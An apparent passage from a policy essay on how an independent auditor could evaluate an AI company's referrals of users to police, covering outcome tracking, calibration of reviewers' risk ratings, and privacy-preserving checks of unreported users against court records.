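The auditor needs to know what happened after each referral, including whether the police acted, whether they found a weapon or a plan, and how the referral harmed the user if they found nothing. The auditor shouldn't use these results to judge whether a particular referral was right. If the police prevent an attack, there may be little evidence that it would have happened, so a successful referral can look like a false alarm.

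Outcomes are more useful across many cases. If the company's reviewers rate each user's risk as low, medium or high, the auditor can check over several years whether the users they rated higher committed more violence. This would reveal overconfidence of the kind DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in AI models, though effective referrals would lower the rate of violence in the high-risk group.

Unreported users are harder to follow. To find out whether they later hurt anyone, somebody has to compare their names with criminal records. Giving the police a list of names would amount to reporting everyone on it, but an independent body could check the names against public court records and return only totals for each risk level. This check would miss users who gave false names and those whose crimes never reached a court.
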